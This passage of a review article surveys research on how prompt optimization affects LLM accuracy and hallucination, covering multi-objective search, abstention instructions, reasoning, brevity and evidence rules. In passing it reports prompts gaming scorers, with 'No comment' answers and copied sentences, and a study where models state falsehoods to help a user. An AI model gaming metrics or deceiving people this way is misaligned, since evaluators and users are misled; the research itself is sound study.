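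The 45% gain on GSM8K is surprising whether it is relative or in percentage points. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the starting accuracy was at most 69% if the gain is relative, or 55% if it is in points. In Shim and colleagues' study, a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters scored 77.2% on GSM8K before any optimization. The prompts that Ruksana and colleagues used for comparison must have been very weak for models of this size.

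The paper's only results table covers three questions a company might ask about customer feedback and none of the six datasets. Scores rise from 78.8% to 87.4% on whether customers are happy with the service, from 65.3% to 75.9% on what the billing issues are, and from 73.15% to 81.6% on whether customers are happy with schedules. These gains of 8 to 11 points, or 11% to 16% in relative terms, are well below the 30–45% in the abstract.

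The system was built to penalize and filter out hallucinations, and it plausibly produced fewer of them, but the study documents this poorly. It also provides no evidence that optimizing for accuracy has the same effect.

### Weights, limits and Pareto fronts

Ruksana and colleagues use a weighted sum, the simplest way to combine two goals. If α is 1, and A and H are the shares of questions answered correctly and falsely, the formula is the same as the threshold penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with β as the number of points a false answer loses. The choice of β determines how confident the model has to be to answer.

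*TruthRL* (2025) adds a term for admitting uncertainty:

truthfulness = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · uncertainty − w₃ · hallucination

Under this score, answering has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty when the chance of being right is greater than (w₂ + w₃)/(w₁ + w₃). *TruthRL* reports that hallucination fell from 43.5% to 19.4% in one comparison. But the method trains the model's weights, which can teach the model when to abstain in a way that a prompt may not. A prompt optimizer could use the same score, but the effect might be much larger or smaller.

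With a hard limit, the developer instead sets a maximum hallucination rate, and the optimizer searches for the most accurate prompt that stays within it. Han and Kim's selection gate was a strict version that allowed no net regression on any requirement.

An optimizer that uses a Pareto front returns every prompt that no other prompt dominates. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The developer picks one of these prompts after the optimization.

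In the invented example with 100 questions, the cautious prompt gave 40 correct answers and no false ones, while the answer-everything prompt gave 53.5 correct and 46.5 false. The improved prompt gave 61 correct and 9 false, or 62.5 correct and 37.5 false with guessing.

| Method | Setting | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | none | Improved with guessing |
| Weighted sum | β = 1 | Improved |
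| Weighted sum | β = 3 | Cautious |
| Hard limit | at most 10% false | Improved |
| Hard limit | at most 5% false | Cautious |
| Pareto front | none | Cautious, improved, and improved with guessing |

The answer-everything prompt is not on the Pareto front because the improved prompt gives more correct answers and fewer false ones. Choosing among the other three means weighing correct answers against false ones, though few developers who compared them would pick the one that guesses.

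Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose a fifth prompt gives 48 correct answers and 6 false ones. No other prompt dominates it, and a hard limit of 7% would select it. In a weighted sum, however, it beats the cautious prompt only if β is below 1.33, and the improved prompt only if β is above 4.33. No β meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects this prompt.

### Finding the right prompt with few evaluations

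Each of these methods must estimate every objective for every candidate prompt, and each estimate requires model calls. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat choosing a prompt as a bandit problem, a standard problem in statistics where the aim is to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts in a fixed number of pulls. Each prompt is a machine, and running it on one randomly chosen input is a pull.

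In each round, their method for hard limits tests the remaining prompts and estimates both objectives. It ranks the prompts that seem to meet the limit by the main objective, followed by those that seem to break it, in order of how close they are to meeting it. It then drops the lowest-ranked prompts and uses the next round's evaluations on the rest. Li and colleagues call a prompt a "deceiver" if it breaks the limit but beats the best permitted prompt on the main objective. If the limit were on hallucination, a prompt that gained accuracy by guessing would be a typical deceiver.

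They tested the approach on 100 candidate prompts for summarizing news, with an average of 3 to 10 evaluations per prompt. The main objective was ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference summary, and the limit was on length. A selected prompt scored zero unless it reached at least 90% of the required brevity score. In the two clearest cases, the new methods achieved more than 80% and 90% of the score of the best permitted prompt, while spreading the evaluations evenly achieved 20% to 50%.

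A variant of the method searches for the Pareto front. Li and colleagues judged it by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of the score chart that the front dominates. With 8 to 10 evaluations per prompt, the variant recovered about 90% of the true front's hypervolume, while even sampling recovered a percentage in the low to mid 80s. Allocating evaluations carefully thus helped much less here than it did with a hard limit.

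Applying these methods to hallucination would probably take more evaluations, because brevity is measured by counting tokens, whereas factual errors are often rare yes-or-no events. For a prompt with a true hallucination rate of 10%, ten evaluations give an estimate with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, and 300 evaluations still leave a standard error of 1.7 points. In Li and colleagues' bound on the chance of choosing the wrong prompt, the number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the smallest relevant gap. If the best permitted prompt only narrowly meets the limit, halving that margin can quadruple the number needed.

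In *MO-CAPO*, Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026) search for a Pareto front of accuracy and running cost. They argue that users find it hard to decide in advance how to weight the two objectives, and that a front lets them see the options before choosing. Their cost measure counts both the tokens a model reads and the more expensive ones it writes. To save evaluations, their method stops testing a new prompt early if a similar prompt on the current front is better on both objectives. The method outperformed a standard evolutionary search in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task.

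Optimizing for several objectives doesn't guarantee a better prompt than the initial one. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) extended GEPA with a Pareto search over accuracy, prompt length and safety, along with a memory of past tasks and an adaptive judge. On 50 difficult maths problems, GPT-4o mini scored 62.4% with the initial prompt, 34.0% with GEPA's prompts and 46.4% with the extended method's. It scored 70.0% with a fixed prompt written for maths reasoning. Singh attributes GEPA's loss to overfitting, since the search used only 30 training problems. The study is small, but comparing only the two optimizers would have shown the extended method's 12-point gain over GEPA and missed its 16-point loss against the initial prompt.

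### When one prompt has to serve several criteria

In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) looked more closely at why such searches stall. They used an extended version of TextGrad to optimize prompts for a judge model that rates summaries from 1 to 5 on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency (factual agreement with the source). They scored each prompt by the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and those of human experts, averaged over the four criteria.

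The researchers compared five ways of organizing the search, each with and without a validation check that rejects worse prompts. One tuned a separate prompt for each of the four criteria. The other four tuned a single prompt for all the criteria, but differed in how much of the written feedback they combined. With Qwen3 models, optimization never beat the initial prompt in six of the eight single-prompt configurations, even though that prompt contained little more guidance than "Rate from 1 to 5". The other two raised the correlation by only 0.012 and 0.007, while separate prompts raised it by 0.031 with the check and 0.015 without.

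One cause was that the model gave vaguer feedback when it had to criticize the prompt on all four criteria at once. Another model rated how specific the feedback was on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average fell from 9.0 to 3.7. The score for feedback on consistency fell most, to about 2.5.

Darshan and Divekar also took the best instruction for each criterion from the separate searches and put all four in one prompt. The average correlation fell from 0.305 to 0.220, below the initial prompt's 0.284, and the correlation for consistency fell from 0.363 to 0.105. They suspect that the long instructions drew attention away from the short ones, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four.

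He and colleagues had more success with their suffix, possibly because they tuned it while it was attached to the main prompt, whereas instructions from independent searches are not tuned in combination. This explanation is only a guess, since the two studies used different tasks and models.

The failure also depends on the model. When Darshan and Divekar repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v4, using the validation check, all five approaches improved on the initial prompt. Separate prompts gained the most (0.117) but started from a much lower score. The single prompts gained 0.026 to 0.039 and finished slightly ahead, at 0.409 to 0.429 compared with 0.403 for the separate prompts.

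The consistency score measures how well a judge recognizes unfaithful summaries, not how often a model writes them, and none of the other figures is a hallucination rate either. The result still matters when optimizing for factuality, because the judge's accuracy limits how well the search can work.

### How often factuality is an objective

The table lists what each of the prompt optimization studies tried to improve.

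| Study | Objectives | Scores the factuality of the model's own answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Truthfulness, informativeness, or both | Yes |
| He and colleagues | ROUGE-1 and AlignScore | Yes, as faithfulness |
| Ruksana and colleagues | Accuracy and hallucination rate | Yes, with few details |
| Darshan and Divekar | Agreement with human ratings on four criteria | No, only a judge's ability to rate it |
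| Li and colleagues | ROUGE-L and brevity | No |
| Büssing and colleagues | Accuracy and running cost | No |
| Singh | Accuracy, prompt length and safety | No |

Three of the seven score the factuality of what the model writes, and only He and colleagues report in detail on a search that combined factuality, measured as agreement with a source text, with a separate measure of quality. None of the studies examined gives checkable results for a prompt search that penalized false answers more than abstentions on questions the model had to answer from memory. The argument about guessing applies most directly to that case.

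Büssing and colleagues describe 11 earlier prompt optimizers with more than one objective, and list none as having factuality among its goals. Five trade performance against prompt length, and the rest deal with security, sentiment, emotional tone, fairness testing or style.

Some studies that mention both prompt optimization and hallucination don't test whether optimizing a prompt makes a model hallucinate less. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) used DSPy to improve a prompt for detecting hallucinated code. Higher accuracy means the detector classifies more scripts correctly, but the model that writes the code makes as many mistakes as before.

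Factuality is probably so rare as an objective partly because it is expensive to measure. Counting tokens costs almost nothing, but checking facts requires reference answers, a source text or a judge model for every response. Automated judges make the search affordable, but a prompt can raise their scores without making the responses more truthful. TruthfulQA's scoring counts "No comment" as true, and AlignScore gives higher scores to copied sentences. A second objective can fix the first problem by giving no credit for empty answers, as Zhou and colleagues' combined score did. Copying is harder to rule out, because a copied sentence can also share many words with the reference summary.

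## Experiments on single instructions

A prompt search usually changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which words made the difference. Researchers can find out by hand-writing prompts that differ in only one instruction and asking the same questions with each. These experiments can show whether an instruction raises accuracy and reduces hallucination together or improves one while worsening the other, but not whether an optimizer would propose that instruction.

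### Permission to say "I don't know"

The most detailed experiment of this kind is by Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*. They used PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The models had to answer from memory. Three of the prompts matter most here:

- The plain prompt told the model to answer the question in a fixed format.
- The permission prompt added that a model that truly didn't know should first say "I don't know".
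- The full prompt kept that permission and also requested a confidence score from 0 to 1. It announced a scoring rule (1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a false one, 0.4 for "I don't know") and listed five norms about honesty and evidence.

With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, coverage was 0.97 for the plain prompt, 0.290 for the permission prompt, and 0.564 for the full prompt. The false-answer rates were 0.533, 0.220, and 0.355, respectively. Multiplying the false-answer rate by coverage gives the share of all questions that received a false answer. With the plain prompt, the model answered about 52% of all questions falsely (0.97 × 0.533) and about 45% correctly (0.97 × 0.467). The table gives the same conversion for all three models.

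| Model | Prompt | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Permission | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini | Full | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission | 48% | 23% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Full | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 31% | 66% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission | 0.2% | 0.02% | 99.8% |
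| Llama 3 8B | Full | 22% | 23% | 55% |

An optimizer that scored prompts only on accuracy would choose the plain prompt for every model, even though that prompt produced the most false answers each time. This is an example of the guessing argument with real prompts. With so many questions, sampling error is only about one percentage point, so the ranking isn't due to chance.

With a fairly small penalty for false answers, the full prompt would score higher than the plain one. For GPT-5 mini, this happens once a false answer loses more than about 0.3 points. Above about 1 point, the permission prompt scores highest, because its extra abstentions then avoid more points in penalties than they lose in correct answers.

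The same instruction affected the models very differently. Gemini's accuracy dropped 8 points and its false answers fell by roughly half, and the rest of the full prompt had almost no further effect. Llama 3 8B answered only about 30 of the 14,267 questions, though it had answered 31% of them correctly under the plain prompt.

The prompt that permitted the model to say "I don't know" also told it to add its best guess each time. Zong and colleagues used these guesses to measure how well the model chose when to abstain. A model may be more willing to abstain when it can still offer an answer, so a prompt that only gives permission might produce fewer abstentions in ordinary use.

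The instructions affected which answers GPT-5 mini committed to much more than how many it knew. If its best guesses count as answers, its accuracy was 45.0% with the full prompt and 44.5% with the same prompt minus the norms. The figures for the plain and permission prompts imply accuracies of about 46% and 48%.

The plain prompt may be less neutral than it looks. In a separate test on SimpleQA-Verified, a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini answered every question under the plain prompt and got 87% wrong. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions when it had no extra instructions. One likely cause is the plain prompt's requirement that every response begin with "Answer:". Zong and colleagues also kept reasoning at its minimum setting, which may have contributed. The two studies may even have used different models, since the appendix of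 *I-CALM* lists GPT-5.5's identifier for GPT-5 mini.

If the format is responsible, a developer could unintentionally encourage guessing. An optimizer that starts from such a prompt would have few abstentions left to remove, so most of its gains would have to come from correcting false answers.

### Announced points, confidence scores and norms

Zong and colleagues also built up the full prompt in steps and took parts away from it. Every version in this table except the plain prompt gives the model permission to say "I don't know". The results are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

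| Prompt | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Confidence score, with 1 point for correct and −1 for false | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| The same, plus 0.4 points for "I don't know" | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| The same, plus norms (the full prompt) | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| Full prompt without the points | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Full prompt without the confidence score | 19% | 7% | 75% |

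Each step from the plain prompt to the full one removed more false answers than correct ones. Announcing a penalty lowered accuracy by less than 2 points and false answers by about 10. Adding the norms lowered accuracy by about 4 points and false answers by 9. Most users would gladly accept the first trade-off.

Removing the request for a confidence score lowered the full prompt's coverage from 56% to 25%. It is less obvious why this request leads the model to answer more. Perhaps the model says "I don't know" less often when it can give a doubtful answer a low score instead. Some of the added false answers therefore came with a warning, which helps users only if their software shows them the score.

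Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, asked ChatGPT for a confidence score on TruthfulQA questions. The share of informative answers rose from 53% to 94%, while the share of true answers fell from 75% to 61%.

GPT-5 mini responded to the scoring rule but didn't use it to calculate when to answer. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a false one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0.4, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%. The model's answers under the full prompt were right 64.5% of the time. It scored about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by abstaining on every question. Its responses to the simpler permission prompt would have scored about 0.45 under the same rule.

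Zong and colleagues also tested more extreme scoring rules without the norms. When they raised the penalty for a false answer from 1 point to 100, answering made sense only above 99% certainty, but the model still answered about 69% of the questions, and its false-answer rate barely changed (41.8% before, 42.5% after). Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 points to 40 had a larger effect, cutting the false-answer rate to 28.5%. At that reward, the model should never have answered, yet the published rates imply that it answered about 43% of the questions.

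This limits what a developer can achieve by stating a confidence threshold in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Announcing points can reduce false answers, but a developer can't set the threshold precisely by choosing the point values. It would be safer to test several announced rules and measure each one's effect.

No single norm accounts for the whole effect. The false-answer rate was 41.8% with no norms and 35.5% with all five. Each norm lowered it when used alone, and "Do not make assumptions without evidence" lowered it most, to 36.5%. The other four together still lowered it to 37.5%. With the evidence norm alone, however, the best guesses that followed abstentions got worse. If those guesses count as answers, 61.4% of all responses were false with this norm alone and 55.5% with no norms. Zong and colleagues don't explain this loss, which didn't occur with all five norms.

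The approach mostly carried over to other models and datasets. In 14 of 15 combinations, the full prompt had a lower false-answer rate than the version with only a stated reward for correct answers and penalty for false ones. The effect was small on TriviaQA, an easier dataset, where GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate was already 14.5% with the plain prompt and fell only to 13.6%.

On the difficult SimpleQA-Verified questions, the model abstained more under the full prompt than under the plain one, but it was not much better at choosing which questions to skip. About 87% of the answers it gave were false under both prompts. The extra abstentions reduced false answers from 87% to 64% of all questions and correct answers from 13% to 9%.

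### Reasoning step by step

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt is among the best-known ways to raise accuracy, and prompt optimizers often arrive at similar phrases. Such an instruction can affect hallucination differently from training a model to reason, which changes the model's weights, often by rewarding correct final answers. Most of the evidence that reasoning may increase hallucination concerns training.

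Step-by-step prompts seem to help factual recall a little. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step ones from several open models. Step-by-step prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, scored by text matching, from 30.3% to 35.1% on PopQA, from 30.3% to 36.6% on HaluEval and from 79.4% to 81.6% on TriviaQA.

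The size of the gain is uncertain, though. When the researchers scored the same model's answers by meaning, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 77.4% on HaluEval but fell from 85.6% to 85.2% on TriviaQA. A gain isn't guaranteed on other tasks either. In the 2023 experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered GPT-4's average on 24 simple language tasks from 80.8% to 59.7%.

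Cheng and colleagues report that reasoning reduces how often models hallucinate, but they count any response that doesn't match the reference answer as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is therefore 100% minus accuracy, so the two can never rise together, and an abstention would count as a hallucination. The study is decent evidence that reasoning can turn false answers into correct ones, but it can't show whether a model also starts to guess.

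Reasoning can help models answer even questions that require no deduction, such as who wrote a certain book. A plausible explanation, from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), is that models store some facts that they can't recall directly. When models trained to reason could think first, they recovered 40–65% of these facts, but under 20% of facts they hadn't stored. If a step-by-step prompt works in the same way, it can replace a false answer with a correct one only if the model has already stored the fact. For the remaining questions, the model still has to decide whether to abstain.

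#### Abstention in models trained to reason

Training a model to reason appears to make it worse at deciding when not to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out necessary information, such as the dog's weight in a question about a dog's dose of a drug.

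The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were trained from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on maths and science questions, which their training had emphasized, and often made up information that the questions left out. A judge model decided what counted as an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

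One of their tests comes closer to measuring the effect of a prompt. They kept s1.1's weights fixed and varied how long it could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy rose with more reasoning, but it got no better at abstaining on GSM8K maths problems with missing information, and got worse on a similar set. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they changed its reasoning effort. All of these models had already learned to reason in training, so the test doesn't show what a step-by-step instruction does to an ordinary model.

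Two other studies of reasoning models partly agree. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qwen3 models checked texts for hallucinations and answered "uncertain" less often with thinking mode on. On one of the paper's datasets, they also caught more hallucinations in that mode, so the added confidence was at least partly justified.

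For instructions alone, the evidence points the other way or shows no effect. In Han and Kim's experiment, optimized prompts led Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering, but it abstained about as often as before once the output cap no longer cut off its responses. On TruthfulQA, step-by-step prompting made answers less informative in all three models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested. With Vicuna 13B, an early open model, it raised the share of true answers from 77% to 99% but lowered the share of informative answers from 32% to zero. It would be a mistake to cite the 24% drop from *AbstentionBench* as an effect of step-by-step prompting.

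#### Whether reasoning hides errors

Reasoning might also make the remaining false answers harder to catch. Cheng and colleagues tested eight automatic methods for detecting hallucinations, with and without step-by-step prompts. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. AUROC was lower with step-by-step prompts in 440 of 768 combinations of prompt, model, dataset, scoring method and detector. That is only 57%, and the count includes losses of any size.

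In one example, a model gave a wrong answer about the actor Walter Matthau's first film both with and without a step-by-step prompt. With the prompt, its output also claimed that reliable sources such as IMDb supported the answer, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Step-by-step prompting most impaired hallucination detectors that relied on the model's own assessment, and had less effect on those that compared several answers to the same question.

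Reasoning could lower AUROC by disguising errors or by correcting the mistakes that were easiest to spot. In the second case, the remaining mistakes would be harder to detect on average, even if none of them had become more convincing. Comparing only the questions that the model got wrong under both prompts would separate the two explanations. Cheng and colleagues found that detector scores for false answers shifted towards "not a hallucination", but the false answers under the two prompts weren't necessarily to the same questions.

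Some of their accuracy figures also look too high. They report 90.2% on CommonsenseQA for Llama 3.1 8B before any reasoning, while Shim and colleagues report 76.2% for the same model. The difference may come from how each team extracted the answers, but it is a reason to be cautious about the exact numbers.

Reasoning can help when the task is to check an answer rather than give one. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo found 21.9% of its own false statements when it judged them directly and 58.2% when it reasoned first. A developer could therefore let the model answer with reasoning and then check the answer with a second reasoning prompt.

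#### An early test of honesty and helpfulness

Reasoning can also lead a model that knows the truth to make false statements. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) had seven models play a guide who advises tourists on which mushrooms to pick. The model knew how much each colour and pattern was worth. It could exaggerate, for example by claiming that spots were worth 2 points instead of 1, and still lead the tourist to the best mushroom.

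The researchers fitted a formula to the models' choices:

utility = λ · helpfulness + (1 − λ) · honesty

λ measures how much weight a model gives to the tourist's success relative to truth, from 0 (only truth matters) to 1 (only success matters). Step-by-step prompting raised λ in four of the seven models, and the statistical support for these increases was very strong. For Mixtral Instruct, λ rose from 0.50 to 0.85. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth in this test, with or without step-by-step prompting.

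The models made these false statements because of what they chose to tell the tourist, not because they lacked knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about factual recall. But in some older models, a reasoning prompt could improve performance on a goal while making answers less truthful. In more realistic versions about housing and restaurant meals, the GPT models tended to be more honest.

### Brevity and confidence

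Optimizing a prompt for exact match may favour brief answers, since extra words can turn a correct answer into a mismatch. But brevity can make it harder for a model to reject a false premise. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish, using questions drawn from reliable sources as well as satire and misleading forum posts. It compared neutral system prompts with ones that demanded brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly". The prompts demanding brevity significantly weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%.

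One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the election. The correct answer, that no such plan exists, takes more words than naming a country. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room for the explanation needed to reject a falsehood. They tried several phrasings of each kind of instruction, so the effect isn't due to one particular wording.

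Therefore, an instruction to be brief may well raise a benchmark score while making some hallucinations more common, though no study here measured both effects on the same questions. When a question's premise is true, the answer "Riyadh" is no more likely to be false than a full sentence that contains it, and a shorter answer leaves less room for false details. The harm should be greatest when users ask about things that never happened.

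Le Jeune and colleagues also varied how confident the user sounded. When a user presented a false claim with "I firmly believe that..." instead of "Could it be true that...", 10 of the 17 models were significantly worse at debunking it, by up to 15%. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, a summary by the company behind the benchmark, notes that Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models resisted this effect, and suggests that training models to be agreeable may cause it.

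This experiment changed the user's tone but didn't instruct the model to sound confident. A smaller study, *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026), comes closer to that because it included ten unanswerable questions with an added demand for a confident answer. GPT-4o mini gave an unsupported answer to five of them. Based on the published totals, it did so for only one of ten other unanswerable questions without the demand. The two sets contained different questions, and a gap of four answers in samples of ten could easily be chance.

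The evidence that demanding an answer increases hallucination is much stronger. When Kalai and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to always guess, its hallucination rate more than tripled. An instruction to sound certain might have the same effect if it stops the model from abstaining. If the instruction only changes the tone, false answers would be just as common but more convincing.

### Strict evidence rules

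The opposite kind of instruction tells the model to abstain unless the supplied evidence supports an answer. Hintsanen tested such a rule on 50 questions with three OpenAI models. Ten came with sufficient evidence. For the other 40, the evidence was missing, contradictory or irrelevant, or the prompt pressured the model to answer anyway.

| Model | Unsupported answers without the rule | With the rule | Needless abstentions with the rule |
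|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 0 of 10 |

The reported accuracy of GPT-4o mini rose from 62% to 98%, but the apparent improvement in both accuracy and hallucination depends on Hintsanen counting correct abstentions as accurate. On the ten answerable questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 90%. An optimizer would therefore reject the rule if it scored only those ten questions, but adopt it if it scored all 50 in Hintsanen's way.

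The rate of one needless abstention in ten is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%. At the upper end, the rule would make a question-answering system nearly useless. The sharp fall in unsupported answers is better established, because it appeared in all three models and involved many more questions.

Models also differ in how reliably they follow the rule. Hintsanen presented 100 TruthfulQA questions with no accompanying text, so the rule required the models to abstain every time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62. Without the rule, none of the three abstained. The test counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one from memory, so the figures measure how often the models followed the rule, not how many falsehoods it prevented.

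A developer may be able to limit needless abstentions by naming the situations in which the model should decline to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a system prompt that did this on both ordinary and reasoning models. The models abstained more often on questions they should have declined, but not significantly more often on answerable ones. The researchers still doubt that a prompt can fix a model's weak reasoning about uncertainty.

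### Emotional appeals

In some early experiments, researchers tried encouragement instead of rules. Li, Wang and colleagues' EmotionPrompt method adds one of 11 sentences to a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career" or "Are you sure?" On TruthfulQA, "Are you sure?" raised ChatGPT's share of true answers from 75% to 87% and its share of informative ones from 53% to 67%. Most of the other sentences also raised both.

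The gain didn't extend to every model. With Vicuna, several of the sentences raised truthfulness to 99% or 100%, but almost none of the answers contained any information. Zhou and colleagues' optimizer found the same loophole with "No comment". The paper's headline improvement in truthfulness also uses the best of the 11 sentences for each model, so it overstates the gain from a sentence chosen in advance. The models date from 2023, which makes the results a poor guide to current models.

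### The instructions compared

In the table, accuracy means correct answers as a share of all answerable questions unless the entry says otherwise. Changes are in percentage points.

| Instruction | Effect on accuracy | Effect on hallucination | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give a best guess | Up 6 for GPT-5 mini, almost no change for o4-mini | Up 56 for GPT-5 mini, up 3 for o4-mini | Strong for models that otherwise abstain |
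| Permission to say "I don't know" | Down 8 to 30 | Down 21 to 66 | Strong on short factual questions, but the size depends heavily on the model |
| Permission with points, confidence score and norms | Down 8 to 9 | Down 22 to 43 | Strong on PopQA, weaker on other datasets |
| Give a confidence score | Up about 18 within the full prompt | Up about 14 within the full prompt | Moderate: mainly one model |
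| Reason step by step | Usually up, by 2 to 6 with text matching | Probably down if the model always answers; effect on abstention unclear | Moderate for accuracy, weak for abstention |
| Be brief | Can raise exact-match scores | Weaker resistance to misinformation in 11 of 17 models | Moderate, but from separate experiments |
| Give a confident answer | Not measured | Possibly up | Weak: ten questions |
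| Answer only from the evidence | Down 10 for two models on answerable questions | Down 30 to 44, counting unsupported answers | Moderate for hallucination, weak for the cost: 50 questions |
| "Are you sure?" | Not measured on the same questions | Down 12 for ChatGPT on TruthfulQA | Weak: models from 2023 |

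## What optimized prompts actually say

Prompt optimizers write in ordinary language, so a developer can compare an optimized prompt with the initial one to see what the search added. The wording often suggests why accuracy rose and whether there is any reason to expect fewer false answers, though it doesn't prove how a model will behave. Most additions fall into five groups.

| Addition | How it can raise accuracy | Likely effect on false answers |
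|---|---|---|
| Output format | The grading program can find and match the answer | Little or none |
| Task procedure | The model makes fewer mistakes in its working | Fewer on similar tasks |
| Domain facts | The model gets information it lacked or failed to recall | Fewer on the questions those facts concern |
| Rules about uncertainty | The model checks more before answering, or abstains less | Fewer or more, depending on the rule |
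| Exploits of the scoring | The score rises without better performance | Depends on the exploit |

### Answer format

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) examined the questions behind one accuracy gain to see what had changed. The study used two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. It compared a one-line prompt with the results of GEPA and of SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a separate document of advice for the model.

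On 250 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, GEPA's prompt raised DeepSeek's exact-match score from 85.2% to 90.8%. The prompt was mostly about how to format the answer. The model had to output only a boxed final answer, keep exact values such as 12π instead of decimals, and write multiple-choice answers in the same notation as the reference answers.

With the new prompt, 18 answers changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18 cases, the model had used up its 4,096 tokens under the initial prompt and returned no answer. In the other six, its initial answer had been equivalent to the reference but in a different notation, such as 106 instead of 106°. Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics.

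Their figures also give a rough count of false answers, assuming that every correct answer was in a readable box. Under the initial prompt, 37 answers scored as wrong. Of these, 24 had no readable box and six were the equivalent answers just described, which leaves up to seven false ones. Under GEPA's prompt, 23 scored as wrong, of which 15 had no readable box, which leaves up to eight. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but these counts show no sign that false answers became rarer.

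Supplying a missing answer or fixing its notation removes no falsehood, so gains of this kind imply nothing about hallucination.

Qwen's score rose from 82.8% to 90.4%, but the cause is less clear here. Only one request timed out under each prompt, so timeouts can't explain the gain. But DeepSeek's 12 missing answers came from requests that counted as successful, and Qwen may have had missing answers of the same kind. GEPA's prompt for Qwen also required boxed answers and warned against exhaustive searches and loops.

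Format advice can lower a score without making answers less true. On HotpotQA, SkillOpt's document for DeepSeek contained advice to prefer full phrases, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". Word overlap with the reference answers fell by 6.2 points. Giummarra and colleagues don't attribute the drop to this rule alone, because GEPA's prompt contained similar advice and its score fell by too little to distinguish from chance.

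### Task procedure and domain facts

Instructions on how to do the task seem to matter more than output format on many benchmarks. Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic to Modular*, divided prompts into a role, context, task instructions and output format, and optimized them with older OpenAI models. They then undid one part of the finished prompts at a time. Restoring the initial task instructions lowered the average score on five datasets by 10.4 points and the GSM8K score by 28 points. Removing the output format lowered the average by 3.5 points but raised the GSM8K score by two.

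Better instructions for a task can remove real errors, but Kulin and colleagues measured only task scores, and on three of the five datasets the score was similarity to a reference text. Their results don't show whether such instructions make a model more truthful on other tasks.

Optimizers also add facts to prompts. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) used a simplified version of GEPA with DeepSeek-V3.2 on graduate-level science questions and on algebra theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The prompts roughly doubled in length and shifted from what the model should do to how. The final algebra prompt explained when to use Eisenstein's criterion, a test for showing that a polynomial can't be factored, and listed useful lemmas from Lean's library. Such additions may well prevent mistakes about polynomials.

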